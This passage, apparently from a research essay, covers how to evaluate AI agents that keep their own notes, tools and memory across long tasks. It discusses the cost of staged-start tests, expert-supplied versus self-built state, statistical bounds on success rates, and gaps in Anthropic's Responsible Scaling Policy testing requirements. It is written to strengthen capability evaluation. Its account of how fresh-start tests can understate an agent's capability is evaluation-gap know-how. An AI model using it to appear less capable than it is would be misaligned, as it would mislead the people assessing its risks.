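Producing the saved states costs more. If only 40% of runs reach the step, the evaluator needs about 50 runs to obtain 20 saved states, for $2,550. The total of about $4,400 is close to the price of 50 whole runs, but it covers 100 attempts at the late step across five conditions. With 95 runs per condition, the total would be about $21,000. These totals exclude paying specialists to write the expert notes and tools, which for some steps could cost more than all the computation.

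An evaluator can save money by using the full comparison only at the weakest step, which matters most to the estimate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues found something similar. When the milestones an agent would rarely pass are all equally hard, the most efficient set of tests divides its runs equally among them and uses almost none on milestones the agent would nearly always pass in the attempts it is allowed.

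### Is supplied state realistic?

One objection to staged starts is that the evaluator may supply a state that no agent would reach. A specialist's notes are probably clearer than an agent's and contain fewer false leads. In SkillsBench, for instance, models did much better with skills written by people than with their own. A test that starts from a state prepared by an expert could therefore greatly overestimate what an agent would do alone.

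The difference between a supplied state and the agent's own matters less if the evaluator uses the result as a bound. If an agent fails at a step even with excellent notes and tools, it will probably also fail with its own. If it succeeds from a fresh start, it is capable of the step whatever state it would have built. If it fails from a fresh start but succeeds with excellent notes and tools, the evaluator needs runs with the agent's real state.

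The upper bound can still be too low, because experts may not know what helps a model. An agent may work better with its own notes, as GPT-6 Astra perhaps did with the shorthand it invented for each game. If the comparison shows that the agent does better with its own state than with expert state, the experts have not found the most helpful state. A small number of failures is also weak evidence, since an agent that fails all 20 runs with expert state could still have a true success rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

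The expert condition also provides a safer starting point for the calculation by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues. Their bound requires a success rate that the agent will not exceed after any history. A rate measured from an empty state is a poor choice for an agent that learns, because the agent may later exceed it. The highest rate among the five conditions, plus an allowance for its margin of error, is a better choice, though no finite set of tests can cover every history.

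Evaluators already face a version of this problem when they ask what a model could do with better prompts or tools. Guidelines from METR (2024) suggest making a basic effort first and then checking which of the remaining failures would be easy to fix with more work. The aim is to estimate what a moderate effort could achieve without making all of it. At a late step in a task, an evaluator using this method would distinguish an agent that fails because it has lost track of a password from one that has all the information but can't work out what to do. Better notes would probably fix the first failure, so the evaluator shouldn't treat it as evidence of safety.

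### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One covers systems that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. Another covers systems that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

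Both thresholds concern what people could accomplish with a system over a whole project. A team on such a project would presumably let its agents keep their notes, tools and history, so accumulated state is relevant to whether a model has crossed either threshold. But none of the policy's thresholds requires a test with accumulated state or specifies a harness or token budget. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe.

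This flexibility lets a developer include tests with accumulated state, but it also lets them rely on tests from a fresh start. To get the missing evidence, a reviewer could ask which step of the pathway the safety argument depends on, what the agent had in its memory and tools when it failed at that step, and whether it failed again with the state from its longest runs.

An assessment's results can go out of date even when the model stays the same. In *Continual Learning Exam*, six models that could revise failed submissions passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in the OpenClaw harness. A developer that retests only after training a new model would miss a change of that size from a new harness or memory system.
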